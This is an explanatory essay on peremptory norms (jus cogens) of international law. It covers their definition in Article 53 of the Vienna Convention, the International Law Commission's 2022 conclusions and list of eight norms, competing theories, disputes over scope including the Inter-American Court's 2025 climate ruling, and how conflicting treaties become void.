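# Peremptory norms of international law: how a minimal floor is entrenched without a world government

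## What peremptory norms are and what entrenchment means

A peremptory norm is a rule of international law that no state may contract out of. The Latin name, jus cogens, means "compelling law", and the usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggressive war. States can set aside most international rules among themselves by agreeing on something else, but a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and only a later rule of the same rank can change the norm. Lawyers still argue about which rules have this status and how a rule acquires it, though few now deny that the category exists.

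### How states make international law

States make most international law themselves, by treaty, which is a written agreement, or by custom. Custom is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. For example, the rule that a host country may not arrest a foreign ambassador was custom long before states wrote it into a treaty in 1961.

Treaty obligations normally depend on consent. The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement in force since 1980. Under Articles 11 to 17, a state takes on a treaty by signing, ratifying or otherwise expressing consent, and under Article 34 a treaty creates no duties for an outside state that has not agreed to them. A party must perform the treaty in good faith, but it can still lawfully limit or change its obligations in several ways. When joining, it can make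 a reservation that excludes or alters a clause for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose. The parties can also amend the treaty, and a party that rejects the amendment keeps the old terms. Article 41 lets two or more parties change a multilateral treaty between themselves, as long as the treaty does not forbid it and the change does not harm the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose.

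Custom depends less on each state's consent than treaties do, since a general custom binds states that never expressly agreed to it. But a state that objects to a customary rule consistently from the start, called a persistent objector, is not bound by it. Two states can also usually agree by treaty to follow a different rule between themselves.

International law mostly lacks the institutions that make, enforce and adjudicate law within a country. There is no world legislature. Every member state has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations. There is no world police force. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction in some form.

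The UN Security Council is the closest thing international law has to an executive. It consists of fifteen states, can impose sanctions and authorise military force, and its decisions bind all UN members. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto its substantive decisions, so the Council cannot take enforcement action against any of them or against a state that one of them protects. All five have nuclear weapons, so enforcement is weakest against the states whose violations could be most dangerous.

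### The definition in Article 53

International law is built on agreement between states, but states cannot agree to set aside a peremptory norm. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention gives the standard definition. The international community of states "as a whole" must accept and recognise such a norm as one that allows "no derogation", and the norm can change "only by a subsequent norm of general international law having the same character". Conclusion 3 of the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) gives the same definition. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law.

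Article 53 defines peremptory norms by their legal effect and by the attitude of states towards them, not by their content. Italy once complained at the UN that this definition was tautological. The International Law Commission added a general description, saying that such norms reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community, apply universally and rank above other international rules. It said that these features are not part of the test for identifying a peremptory norm. Because peremptory norms apply universally, there can be none for just one region or one pair of states, and a state that persistently objects to one is still bound by it.

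In law, a rule is entrenched when it is harder to change or remove than ordinary rules. Many national constitutions entrench basic rights by requiring more than a simple majority to amend them. Peremptory status has a similar effect on rules among states, but national constitutions usually have courts and police to enforce them.

### Derogation and breach

Suppose that two states sign a treaty to trade slaves. If the ban on slavery were an ordinary customary rule, the treaty could displace it between them, as treaties often do with such rules. But because the ban is peremptory, the treaty is void, and neither state can demand delivery under it or cite it as a defence. Entrenchment prevents derogation, which means setting a rule aside by legal means, as the two states tried to do here.

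Now suppose that a third state signs nothing and secretly runs camps of enslaved workers. There is no treaty to strike down. The state has broken a rule that remains in force, which makes its conduct a breach, and the people in the camps are no freer for the rule's high rank. Entrenchment blocks the legal exit from a rule. It does not by itself prevent anyone from breaking it. (If the two treaty partners go ahead and ship slaves anyway, they too commit breaches, whatever their void treaty provides.)

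Johnston (2018), in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*, distinguishes violation from derogation by the kind of act involved. A violation is factual conduct that fails to comply with an obligation, while a derogation is a legal act, open only to those with the power to make international law. Every binding rule forbids its own violation, so a fishing quota and the ban on slavery impose the same basic duty to comply, but the ban is also immune to derogation. Serious breaches of peremptory norms also create special duties for other states, but only after the harm has begun.

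Writers disagree about what counts as derogation. On a narrow view, it covers only attempts by a limited group of states to contract out of the norm among themselves. On a broad view, which Johnston defends and attributes to most writers, it covers any rule that would make conduct contrary to the norm lawful. The broad view fits the law on state responsibility, under which a state can sometimes excuse breaching an obligation on grounds such as necessity, but can never excuse breaching a peremptory one. So the slave-holding state in the example could not plead an economic emergency.

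A breach is not a derogation on either view, but the choice between the two views matters most for the ban on the use of force, because states may lawfully fight in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If derogation means only contracting out within a group, a peremptory norm can have exceptions that are open to every state. If it means any permission to act against the norm, a peremptory norm can have no exceptions, and some writers have therefore doubted that the ban on force is peremptory. Johnston answers that the ban does not cover self-defence and authorised force, so they are not exceptions to it.

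A peremptory norm can be lawfully modified if the international community of states as a whole accepts a new peremptory norm in its place. In practice, breaking a rule can be hard to distinguish from trying to change it, because custom grows out of what states do. A state that openly breaks a customary rule and claims a right to do so is also proposing a new rule, and if the old rule is an ordinary custom, enough imitators might establish the new one. A peremptory norm is much better protected against this kind of erosion, because its replacement would need the same near-universal acceptance as the original.

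A floor is a small set of prohibitions meant to hold for everyone, while all other rules stay open to change. The examples of the secret slave-holder and the two slave-trading partners together illustrate the central problem, which is whether a floor can last without a single sovereign to protect it. A ban may survive as law for decades while governments go on breaking it, so its legal survival and states' compliance need separate evidence.

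### From forbidden treaties to a list of eight norms

The idea is much older than the modern doctrine. In a 2016 United Nations report, Dire Tladi, the South African jurist who led the Commission's work on the subject, traced it to Roman law, under which private agreements could not override certain public rules. In the eighteenth century Emer de Vattel argued similarly that states could not alter the "necessary law of nations" by treaty. Most nineteenth-century lawyers came to base international law on the will of states, though some, such as Otfried Nippold, still considered a treaty permitting slavery invalid. The idea remained largely theoretical. Johnston notes that by the end of the Second World War no concrete case had involved jus cogens, and international judges had mentioned it only in separate or dissenting opinions.

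The best-known early statement is a 1937 article by the Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross, "Forbidden Treaties in International Law". Verdross argued that every state has moral tasks: to keep law and order, to defend itself against attack, to care for the well-being of its people and to protect its nationals abroad. He considered a treaty immoral, and therefore void, if it prevented a state from carrying out these tasks. One of his examples was a treaty that forced a state to cut its army until it was defenceless.

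That example was obviously aimed at the Treaty of Versailles, which had limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers. Hitler had openly discarded the limit in March 1935. Lange (2018), in *Challenging the Paris Peace Treaties, State Sovereignty, and Western-Dominated International Law*, shows that Verdross had already used the same reasoning in German to declare the treaty void, and reads the 1937 article as in part an after-the-fact justification of German rearmament. The British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht warned in 1937 that a doctrine of immoral treaties would invite lawbreakers to release themselves from their obligations.

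Lauterpacht changed his mind after the war. As the Commission's rapporteur on the law of treaties, he proposed in 1953 that a treaty should be void if carrying it out would violate overriding principles of international law, but only if the International Court of Justice had declared it void. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a later rapporteur, brought the term jus cogens into the drafts in 1958, and Humphrey Waldock's 1963 draft became the basis for the final negotiation. By then Verdross was also a member of the Commission. In *Jus Dispositivum and Jus Cogens in International Law*, Verdross (1966) recalled a colleague's remark that his 1937 article had "foreshadowed the solution" in the draft.

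States settled the text at a Vienna conference of 110 nations, held in two long sessions in 1968 and 1969 (Dalton, *The Treaty on Treaties*). Many African and Asian governments wanted a way out of disadvantageous treaties that colonial powers had imposed on them, while Western governments stressed that agreements must be kept (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Reining in the "Unruly Horse" of Jus Cogens*). According to Lange, Soviet and East German lawyers also had hopes for the doctrine, and had argued that higher principles made the NATO treaty unlawful. A French delegate warned that jus cogens would sow "seeds of insecurity" in international relations, and the British representative observed that one state's jus cogens might not be another's.

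Article 53 nevertheless passed by 87 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions. Lange lists the opponents as Australia, Belgium, France, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Monaco, Switzerland and Turkey. The conference adopted the whole treaty on 22 May 1969 by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's printing of the *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). France, which objected to Article 53, cast the only vote against the treaty.

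The supporters wanted the doctrine for different and partly incompatible purposes, and the article they voted for names no peremptory norm. Lange thinks this openness probably accounts for part of the doctrine's success. It also means the 1969 vote is good evidence of agreement on the category, but much weaker evidence of agreement on what belonged in it.

The International Court of Justice avoided the term for decades and first expressly relied on the concept in 2006, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2015 with Tladi as its rapporteur, although Tladi's United Nations report records that France, the Netherlands and the United States had doubted whether it should. In 2022 the Commission adopted 23 conclusions on how to identify peremptory norms and what legal consequences they have. The conclusions are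 guidance, not a treaty. *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, the Commission's online history of the project, records that the General Assembly postponed its discussion of them in December 2022. The Assembly took note of them a year later.

An annex to the conclusions lists eight norms:

- the ban on aggression, the gravest form of unlawful force by one state against another;
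- the ban on genocide;
- the ban on crimes against humanity, such as murder or enslavement as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war;
- the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the ban on slavery;
- the ban on torture;
- the right of self-determination, by which a people may decide its own political status.

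The International Law Commission called the list non-exhaustive and included in it only norms it had described as peremptory in earlier work. It did not try to settle what each norm covers.

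## How a norm joins the protected list, and what is disputed about the list

The International Law Commission compiled its list of eight norms without applying the test for peremptory status set out in the same document. It explained that checking each norm would have required a separate detailed study, and that the project was about method. Almost all governments accept the test, but disagreement over the list held up the whole text in the General Assembly for a year.

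### The two-step test

Under Conclusion 4, a peremptory norm must belong to general international law, and the international community of states as a whole must accept and recognise it as peremptory. Both requirements need evidence, and the Commission stressed that a norm's importance is no substitute for that evidence.

General international law here means rules that apply equally to every state. Most peremptory norms start as custom. The Commission said that treaty provisions or general principles of law might also serve as a basis, though it found little practice of this kind. South Africa, which otherwise supported the conclusions, objected to the mention of treaties. The disagreement has limited practical effect, because a treaty rule can also become custom when states outside the treaty come to treat it as law.

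The requirement of separate acceptance is the more demanding one. States can regard a rule as law and still believe that they may agree to set it aside. All states accept that a host country may not arrest an ambassador, for example, but two states could validly agree to let their police arrest each other's diplomats. For a norm to be peremptory, states must also accept that no such agreement could make the prohibited conduct lawful.

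Evidence of that conviction can come from almost anything that reveals a government's views. Conclusion 8 mentions public statements, official legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, constitutions, legislation, national court decisions, treaties and resolutions of international organisations. No single item is conclusive on its own. Weighing a treaty or resolution means looking at votes, abstentions, reservations and ratifications, and at how governments explained their votes. Canada suggested also counting acceptance by international and non-governmental organisations, but the Commission treated these organisations' positions only as context. International court judgments and scholarly writings can help establish what states accept, but they do not themselves count as acceptance.

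The ban on torture shows how a court uses such evidence. In a 2012 case between Belgium and Senegal, the International Court of Justice held that the ban is customary law and has become peremptory. It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and a 1975 General Assembly resolution. It added that almost all states had written the ban into their own law, and that torture is regularly condemned in national and international forums. This is strong evidence that states prohibit torture, but much of it does not directly show whether they think a treaty could permit it. In effect, the court inferred from states' wide and firm support for the ban that it allows no derogation. That inference is reasonable for torture, since no government claims a right to set the ban aside by treaty. Applied to a less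 settled norm, the same reasoning would skip the requirement that separates peremptory norms from ordinary custom, which is that states accept that no derogation is allowed.

Courts sometimes reject claims that a norm is peremptory. In *Buell v. Mitchell*, a 2001 case that the Commission cites, an American federal appeals court considered whether the death penalty violated a peremptory norm. Only sixty-one countries, about 32 per cent, had completely abolished capital punishment. The court concluded that abolition was not even a customary rule, so it could not be a peremptory one.

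Under Conclusion 7, a norm needs acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States", but not all of them. This threshold goes back to the Vienna conference, where governments added an acceptance requirement to the definition in the Commission's 1966 draft. The Iraqi lawyer Mustafa Yasseen, who chaired the conference's drafting committee, explained that the words "as a whole" meant that a very large majority would be enough. If every state had to agree, a single government could block a ban on conduct it was planning. The Commission set no percentage, but it said the majority must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures, so a large bloc of like-minded countries would not be enough.

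Persistent objectors lose their usual exemption for the same reason. Their objections do not stop a customary rule from forming among other states, and if the international community later accepts that rule as peremptory, the objections no longer have any effect. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional monitoring body, took this position in *Michael Domingues v. United States* (2002), a case about executing people for crimes they committed before the age of 18. In response to an argument about persistent objection, it held that peremptory norms bind states "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence". The Commission could not compel the United States to stop these executions, which ended there in 2005 when the US Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional.

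### Why a norm binds a state that rejects it

The test describes how a norm becomes peremptory, but not why a majority may bind a dissenting state when international law rests largely on consent. Two well-known critics doubted that anyone had a good explanation for this.

Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, argued in "Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?" (1983) that ranking some norms above others would damage a system meant to let states with different values coexist as equals. He saw no reliable way to tell which norms ranked higher, and feared that a few influential states would speak for the "international community" and impose their preferences on the rest. Anthony D'Amato, an American scholar, satirized the doctrine in "It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's Jus Cogens!" (1990). He complained that the category was so poorly defined that any writer could add a favourite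 norm to it, and called for a theory of what peremptory norms are for, how they arise and how states can change them.

One explanation is that a peremptory norm binds even a state that rejects it because that state consented to the procedure for making such norms. On this view, states agreed in Article 53 that the international community as a whole can create norms from which no state may depart. Antonio de Luna, a member of the Commission, said in 1966 that states created jus cogens "not as individuals but as organs of the international community".

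This account fits the two-step test, and it answers D'Amato on how the norms arise and change, which both happen through the same process of acceptance. It is less convincing about the original agreement. France voted against the Vienna Convention and never joined it. The United States has not ratified it either, although it has endorsed the Article 53 criteria. Both countries do take part in a legal order where nearly everyone uses the Article 53 definition, but if that counts as consent, consent means little more than acquiescence. Weil's worry about who speaks for the community also remains, though the need for a representative majority reduces it.

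Natural lawyers such as Verdross hold instead that some treaties are void because what they permit is wrong, whatever states may think. On this view, a government cannot escape the ban on slavery by rejecting it. A few courts have used similar language, including an American federal appeals court that in 1996 described peremptory norms as "universally binding by their very nature".

Natural law easily explains why a peremptory norm binds a state that rejects it, but the charge of indeterminacy is harder to answer for natural law than for the other theories. Verdross used moral reasoning to argue that Germany was released from the Treaty of Versailles, and there was no agreed procedure for deciding whether he was right. Natural law is also hard to reconcile with Article 53, which allows states to replace one peremptory norm with another, because a majority of governments cannot replace a moral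 truth.

Lawyers who speak of international public order begin with an analogy to contracts. A national court will not enforce a contract to commit murder, because it harms someone who is not a party to it and threatens the order on which all contracts depend. Argentina's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about treaties in 2004, saying that peremptory norms protect states from agreements that go against the general interests of the community of states. Germany's Constitutional Court described the norms that year as "indispensable to the existence of public international law".

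The analogy explains well why two states cannot release each other from the ban on aggression, since the victim would be a third state. The claim that the norms are indispensable is harder to defend. International law existed for centuries alongside legal slavery, colonial rule and lawful wars of conquest. The rule that states must keep their agreements, which international law could hardly do without, is not among the eight norms. Someone still has to decide which interests count as public order, and Weil did not want to leave that decision to a few powerful governments.

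Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent offered a more systematic theory in "A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens" (2009). A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a guardian, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a state is a fiduciary for the people subject to its power, and that its sovereign authority depends on this relationship. No trustee has the authority to enslave or torture a beneficiary. On their theory, a state that does these things therefore acts outside its sovereign authority, and its refusal to consent to the ban has no legal effect.

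The fiduciary theory's criterion has the advantage of not depending on a count of governments. The theory closely fits the bans on slavery and torture. It needs a further argument to cover the ban on aggression, because the people attacked were not under the invader's authority beforehand. The theory leaves less room for disagreement about which norms are peremptory, but lawyers can still disagree about what a trustee state owes its people. For instance, the Commission regards the right to education as very important but not peremptory, and someone reasoning from a trustee's duties could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

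The choice between these theories matters little for the core of the list, because each supports bans on genocide and slavery. It matters more for borderline cases, where D'Amato's complaint is still persuasive. International courts have declared several other norms peremptory, including the right of access to justice, equality before the law and the principle that courts may not punish acts that were not crimes when committed. None of these appears in the annex in that form, and no authority has the final say on whether they qualify. The International Court of Justice is the obvious body to settle such questions, but the Commission observed that the Court has been reluctant to pronounce on peremptory norms.

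### Disputes over what the norms cover

Even a norm that is safely on the list can have uncertain boundaries. In 1966 the Commission called the UN Charter's ban on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory norm. In 2001 it referred instead to the ban on aggression, which is considerably narrower, and the 2022 annex kept that wording. A patrol that crosses a border and fires on a guard post, for example, has used unlawful force, but few governments would consider the incident grave enough to count as aggression.

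State opinion supports both the broader norm against the use of force and the narrower one against aggression. Pakistan told the General Assembly in 1979 that the principle of non-use of force was jus cogens. The states that the Commission cites on aggression include Ghana and Uruguay in 1968, and Belarus and Mozambique fifty years later.

Whether the whole ban on force is peremptory, or only the ban on aggression, affects how the law can change. Some governments have claimed a right to use force without Security Council approval in order to stop atrocities. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory and many more governments came to accept this right, an ordinary customary rule might make some of these interventions lawful. If the whole ban is peremptory, the new rule would also have to be accepted as a peremptory norm, as A. C. de Beer and Dire Tladi pointed out in a 2019 article on air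 strikes against Syria.

The broader reading therefore protects better against gradual erosion, but the narrower one has better evidence behind it. In 2001 the Commission said it was "generally agreed" that the ban on aggression is peremptory, a stronger phrase than it used for the other norms it discussed there. The narrower reading also avoids the old difficulty about exceptions, since lawful self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council are not aggression.

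It is even less certain which rules of war count as "basic". A 2006 report by a study group of the Commission equated the "basic rules" with the ban on attacking civilians. At the other extreme, Greece's Special Supreme Court in 2002 described the provisions of the 1907 Hague Regulations as jus cogens, and those regulations cover matters as technical as the taxes an occupying army may collect. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called many humanitarian rules "intransgressible", which the Commission takes as a sign of peremptory status, but the court expressly declined to decide whether they were jus cogens. Hardly anyone doubts that the ban on killing prisoners is basic, but it is much less clear whether the same is true of the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value, which armies apply by judgement and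 often dispute.

Self-determination raises the most political question, because a broad version could break up existing states. Its application to colonies is well established. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice, in its opinion on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, called the right peremptory in cases of foreign occupation. Most governments deny that it gives a minority inside an independent country a general right to secede. Some lawyers would allow secession as a last resort against extreme oppression, but the states that support this view fall far short of a large majority. The annex lists the right but does not specify which peoples hold it or whether it can ever justify secession.

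### How governments received the text

The General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee debated the conclusions in October 2022. *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* (Tladi, 2024) reports that most governments that spoke welcomed the text, including some with reservations about particular provisions. The Nordic countries praised it but were cautious about the annex. Even the main critics accepted the basic test. The United States wanted to keep Conclusion 4, while Israel objected to the standard of evidence but not to the two requirements. Only Armenia rejected the method itself, arguing that these norms rest on moral law, not state practice.

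The critics had three main complaints. They disliked the general description of peremptory norms as protecting fundamental values. They objected to the commentary's statement that even Security Council decisions create no obligations if they conflict with a peremptory norm. And they opposed the annexed list of norms, which caused the most trouble. Some governments said the Commission had ignored its own test in compiling the list. Some said the list included norms that did not qualify, and others said it left out norms that did. Morocco made all of these points. Michael Wood, a British member of the Commission, had warned in 2019 that governments would inevitably contest any list and that attaching one would make the rest of the text harder to accept.

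States negotiated a resolution in private. Tladi reports that Israel, Morocco, China and Cameroon were the most vocal opponents of listing self-determination. Australia proposed a compromise under which the Assembly would attach the conclusions to its resolution without mentioning the list, which the United States and the United Kingdom could accept. The chair then used a silence procedure, in which a draft goes forward unless a state objects before a deadline. China, Morocco and Cameroon objected because of the annex, and Russia objected for a different reason. South Africa and Sierra Leone also objected, but only afterwards and for tactical reasons, because they had wanted stronger support for the conclusions.

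Tladi points out that all four opponents face allegations of breaching norms on the list: China over its treatment of minorities, Morocco in Western Sahara, Cameroon in its English-speaking regions and Russia in Ukraine. Their opinions still count as evidence of what states accept, but four governments, or even ten, could not demote a norm that a very large majority had accepted. This is correct under the test, but the governments that stayed silent do not necessarily accept every norm on the list. They only let a cautiously worded resolution pass, which is a much smaller commitment. Tladi also had an interest in defending the project, having led it. A better argument for the list is that states did not object when the Commission named largely the same norms in 2001.

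After the postponement, governments compromised on a less ambitious draft. The Sixth Committee approved it without a vote on 17 November 2023, and Slovakia's delegate cited the approval as proof that the committee's tradition of consensus could work, according to the United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session*. Some states joined the consensus without fully endorsing the text. The British delegate said that the conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice" (United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations, *Explanation of Position*, 2023). Singapore's delegate, Khng, recalled that Singapore had already given its views (*Explanation of Position*, 2023).

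The full Assembly adopted the draft resolution on 7 December 2023 as Resolution 78/109. It welcomed the end of the International Law Commission's work and took note of the conclusions, the annex and the commentaries, along with the "range of comments and observations" from governments. The Commission had recommended that the Assembly attach the conclusions to its resolution and commend them to states, but the Assembly did neither. The resolution set no date for returning to the subject. The conclusions were never binding, so their legal status did not change, but a court that cites the annex cannot claim that the Assembly endorsed it.

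### A peremptory ban on irreversible environmental damage?

A bold recent attempt to add to the list came from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights. In January 2023 Chile and Colombia asked the court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The court received written observations from more than 600 contributors, adopted its advisory opinion on 29 May 2025 and released it on 3 July (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). The judges voted four to three (I-CONnect, *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*) to declare a peremptory ban on human conduct that may irreversibly affect "the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem".

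In 1976 the International Law Commission described obligations essential to protecting the human environment, such as bans on massive pollution of the air or seas, as peremptory, but it did not include them in its 2022 annex. In *La Oroya v. Peru* (2023), the Inter-American Court called for the "progressive recognition" of a peremptory ban on serious and irreversible environmental damage, and in 2025 it treated the ban as existing law.

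*Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the official summary from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, sets out the court's reasoning. Human rights are of no use on a planet that cannot support healthy life. Peremptory norms already protect some of those rights, and international law would undermine that protection if it did not also categorically prohibit destroying the conditions on which the rights depend. The court drew on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts should interpret rights and obligations so that they achieve their purpose. It added that the ban was necessary, reflected universal values and was compatible with existing law. It concluded that all states must cooperate to end conduct that violates the ban.

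The argument makes a good case for having such a norm, but the two-step test requires evidence that states have accepted one. The argument is also too broad. Life, health and freedom from torture depend on many conditions besides a stable climate, so the same reasoning could produce peremptory rules on pandemics, nuclear arsenals or advanced AI that no government had agreed to. The Commission allows that general principles of law may be a basis for peremptory norms, but states would still have to separately accept the norm as peremptory.

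Peremptory norms are universal, and states were almost unanimous in telling the Commission that regional ones cannot exist. The Inter-American Court, though a regional court, therefore had to find that the whole world accepts the norm, and it offered little evidence from outside the Americas. It did say that states had reached a consensus on existential risks and the conduct that causes them, but states can agree that conduct is dangerous without accepting that no treaty may ever permit it.

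In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, Markus Gehring defends the ruling but concedes that the court did not follow the Commission's method. He suggests that the requirement of acceptance should be more flexible when human survival is at stake. He also points to the positions that states took in separate climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice, where Vanuatu, El Salvador, Panama, Ghana, Burkina Faso and Kiribati, among others, argued that some environmental or climate norms are, or may be, peremptory. These states come from several regions, but they are far too few to make up a very large majority, and some of them spoke only of a possible or emerging norm. Other states explicitly denied that climate norms are peremptory.

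The three judges who rejected the new norm were the court's president, Nancy Hernández López, and judges Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg. One dissent, issued with the ruling (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025), praised the court's opinion as a precedent for climate justice but opposed both the peremptory ban and recognizing nature as a holder of rights.

Later commentary has been divided. DPLF, a human rights organisation that works on Latin America, published *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)*, which identifies gaps in the court's reasoning on the ban. Hernández López and Pérez Goldberg had already noted several of them. Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (June 2026) calls the finding the "most legally audacious" part of the opinion.

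The International Court of Justice gave its climate opinion on 23 July 2025, less than three weeks after the Inter-American Court released its ruling. It found that states owe duties to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole, which makes them obligations erga omnes, but it did not declare any of these duties peremptory. For now the ban is best described as a candidate for peremptory status. One regional court has endorsed it by a one-vote majority, and under Conclusion 9 a court's decision can help show what states accept but cannot replace their acceptance.

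### Does vagueness help?

Vagueness has helped states agree on the category of peremptory norms. Article 53 passed in 1969 without naming a single norm. The 2022 conclusions drew objections mainly because they listed specific norms, even though the list came with no definitions and many disclaimers. A year later, the Assembly reached consensus on a resolution that endorsed nothing specific. If the negotiators in Vienna had insisted on settling the scope of self-determination first, Article 53 might not exist.

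But a vague norm is easier to evade. A government can affirm the norm while denying that it applies, as Russia did in 2022 when it described its invasion of Ukraine as self-defence. States that disagree about whether a breach has occurred will also find it harder to act together against the offender.

States could leave the general idea of jus cogens open without making the bans on genocide, slavery and torture much weaker, because treaties define all three (in 1948, 1926 and 1984 respectively). Hard cases remain, and genocidal intent is notoriously difficult to prove, but a government generally knows what it must not do. An agreed definition does not always settle what is banned, since aggression has had a UN definition since 1974 and governments still argue about what counts. But a ban with no agreed definition gives very little guidance. The Inter-American Court gave examples of forbidden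 harm, including the irreversible loss of primary forests and severe disruption of the carbon cycle, but it set no threshold that a government could apply to a single coal mine.

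## How the norms resist repeal: void treaties and the amendment rule

States cannot get rid of a peremptory norm by most of the usual legal routes, including treaties, contrary custom and votes in international organisations. The only route Article 53 expressly leaves open is replacement by a norm of the same rank, and there is no accepted example of states using it.

### When another rule conflicts with a norm

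A peremptory norm's effect on a conflicting treaty depends on which came first. Suppose two states sign a trade agreement today with forty articles, one of which obliges each state to return the other's escaped slaves. Because the ban on slavery already exists, Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes the whole agreement void from the start, including the thirty-nine articles about trade. Tladi (2018), in *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)*, recounts that some members of the International Law Commission in the 1960s thought it wrong to void an entire treaty over one small part. The majority considered the norms too fundamental to let the rest stand, and pointed out that the parties could revise the treaty themselves.

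Article 71 requires the parties to the void agreement to undo, as far as possible, anything they have already done in reliance on the slavery article, and to bring their relations into line with the ban. They need not reverse the tariff cuts, since the duty to undo covers only acts based on the conflicting provision.

Now suppose the two states signed the same agreement in 1750, when slavery was legal. Under Article 64, the agreement "becomes void and terminates" when the ban becomes peremptory, but it is valid until then. The trade articles can survive if they can operate without the slavery article, if that article was not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and if continuing with the rest would not be unjust. The parties also keep rights they have already acquired, unless keeping them would itself violate the new norm. For example, a state could keep a warehouse it had acquired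 under the agreement, but it could not keep enslaved people there.

The International Law Commission took the same approach to other kinds of law. A customary rule that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm does not come into existence, even if states follow the practice and believe it lawful. A state can otherwise bind itself by a unilateral promise, but a promise to join an ally's war of aggression creates no obligation. Decisions of international organisations create no obligations to the extent that they conflict with a peremptory norm. The Commission applied this to the Security Council too, though it thought a Council resolution was highly unlikely to conflict with a norm on its face. The United Kingdom objected that no state practice supported a right to disobey the Council on this ground.

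A state cannot escape a peremptory norm by leaving a treaty either. The Commission observed in its commentary to the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that even the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions expressly allow their parties to withdraw. A state that withdrew from the Genocide Convention would no longer have duties under it, but the ban on genocide would still bind that state because the ban also exists outside the treaty. Similarly, a state's reservation to a treaty article on torture may limit how the article applies to that state, but does not affect the peremptory ban.

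### How a state challenges a treaty

Some governments at the Vienna conference shared Lauterpacht's early fear that lawbreakers would abuse the doctrine. France complained that no court would control the use of "such a new and imprecise notion". The worry was reasonable, because the International Law Commission had found that governments accusing another party of breaking a treaty had often decided to end the treaty for other reasons and mainly wanted a pretext.

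Under Articles 65 and 66 of the Vienna Convention, a party that considers a treaty void must notify the other parties in writing and state what it proposes to do. It must give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it can go ahead. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find no solution within twelve months, any party to a dispute about a peremptory norm can take it to the International Court of Justice, unless they agree on arbitration instead.

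This procedure does not bind every state. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* has 119 parties, compared with the UN's 193 members, and several parties have made reservations to the clause about the Court. In Conclusion 21, the International Law Commission recommended a similar procedure for all states, with the same three-month and twelve-month periods, and extended it to rules other than treaties. The last step differs from the Convention's. If the objecting state offers to submit the dispute to the Court or to another binding procedure, the challenger should wait for the ruling. If nobody has made such an offer after twelve months, the procedure no longer prevents the challenger from acting. Although the recommendation is not binding, it gives a state that wants to save a treaty a reason to accept adjudication.

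Tladi argues that a conflicting treaty is void automatically and that a court ruling only confirms this. The international lawyer Giorgio Gaja had argued that the treaty would be void only if a party took some action. Tladi's view fits the wording of Article 53 better, but Gaja's is closer to what would happen in practice. If two governments are satisfied with an unlawful treaty, neither has any reason to notify the other that it is void. If they agree to invade a third state, that state has the most reason to complain but is not a party to the treaty. Tladi found it unclear whether an outside state could bring such a case to the Court under Article 66.

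### Treaties that courts and governments have called void

The clearest judicial statement that a treaty was void came from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993). The case concerned compensation for the killing of several members of the Saramaka, a people descended from escaped slaves. The Inter-American Commission had cited an eighteenth-century agreement between the Saramaka and the Netherlands as evidence of the community's autonomy, but the agreement also required the Saramaka to capture and return escaped slaves. The court held that the agreement, if it was a treaty at all, was void because it contradicted a peremptory norm that had emerged later.

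The remark was hypothetical, and slavery in Suriname had ended in 1863, so the ruling did not release anyone from a duty that was being enforced. The Special Court for Sierra Leone came close to the question in 2004. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia accused of war crimes, had claimed immunity, but the court's statute gave none to heads of state. The court held that it had to apply this provision because the provision did not conflict with any peremptory norm. It apparently would have refused to apply one that did.

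Governments have occasionally called particular treaties void. In 1963 the Netherlands gave the example of the 1938 Munich Agreement, which transferred part of Czechoslovakia to Germany. Munich is a poor test of Article 53, however, because Germany obtained the territory by threatening war, and a separate rule in the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained that way. In December 1979, just after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, wrote that the Soviet-Afghan friendship treaty would be void if it really did support such an intervention.

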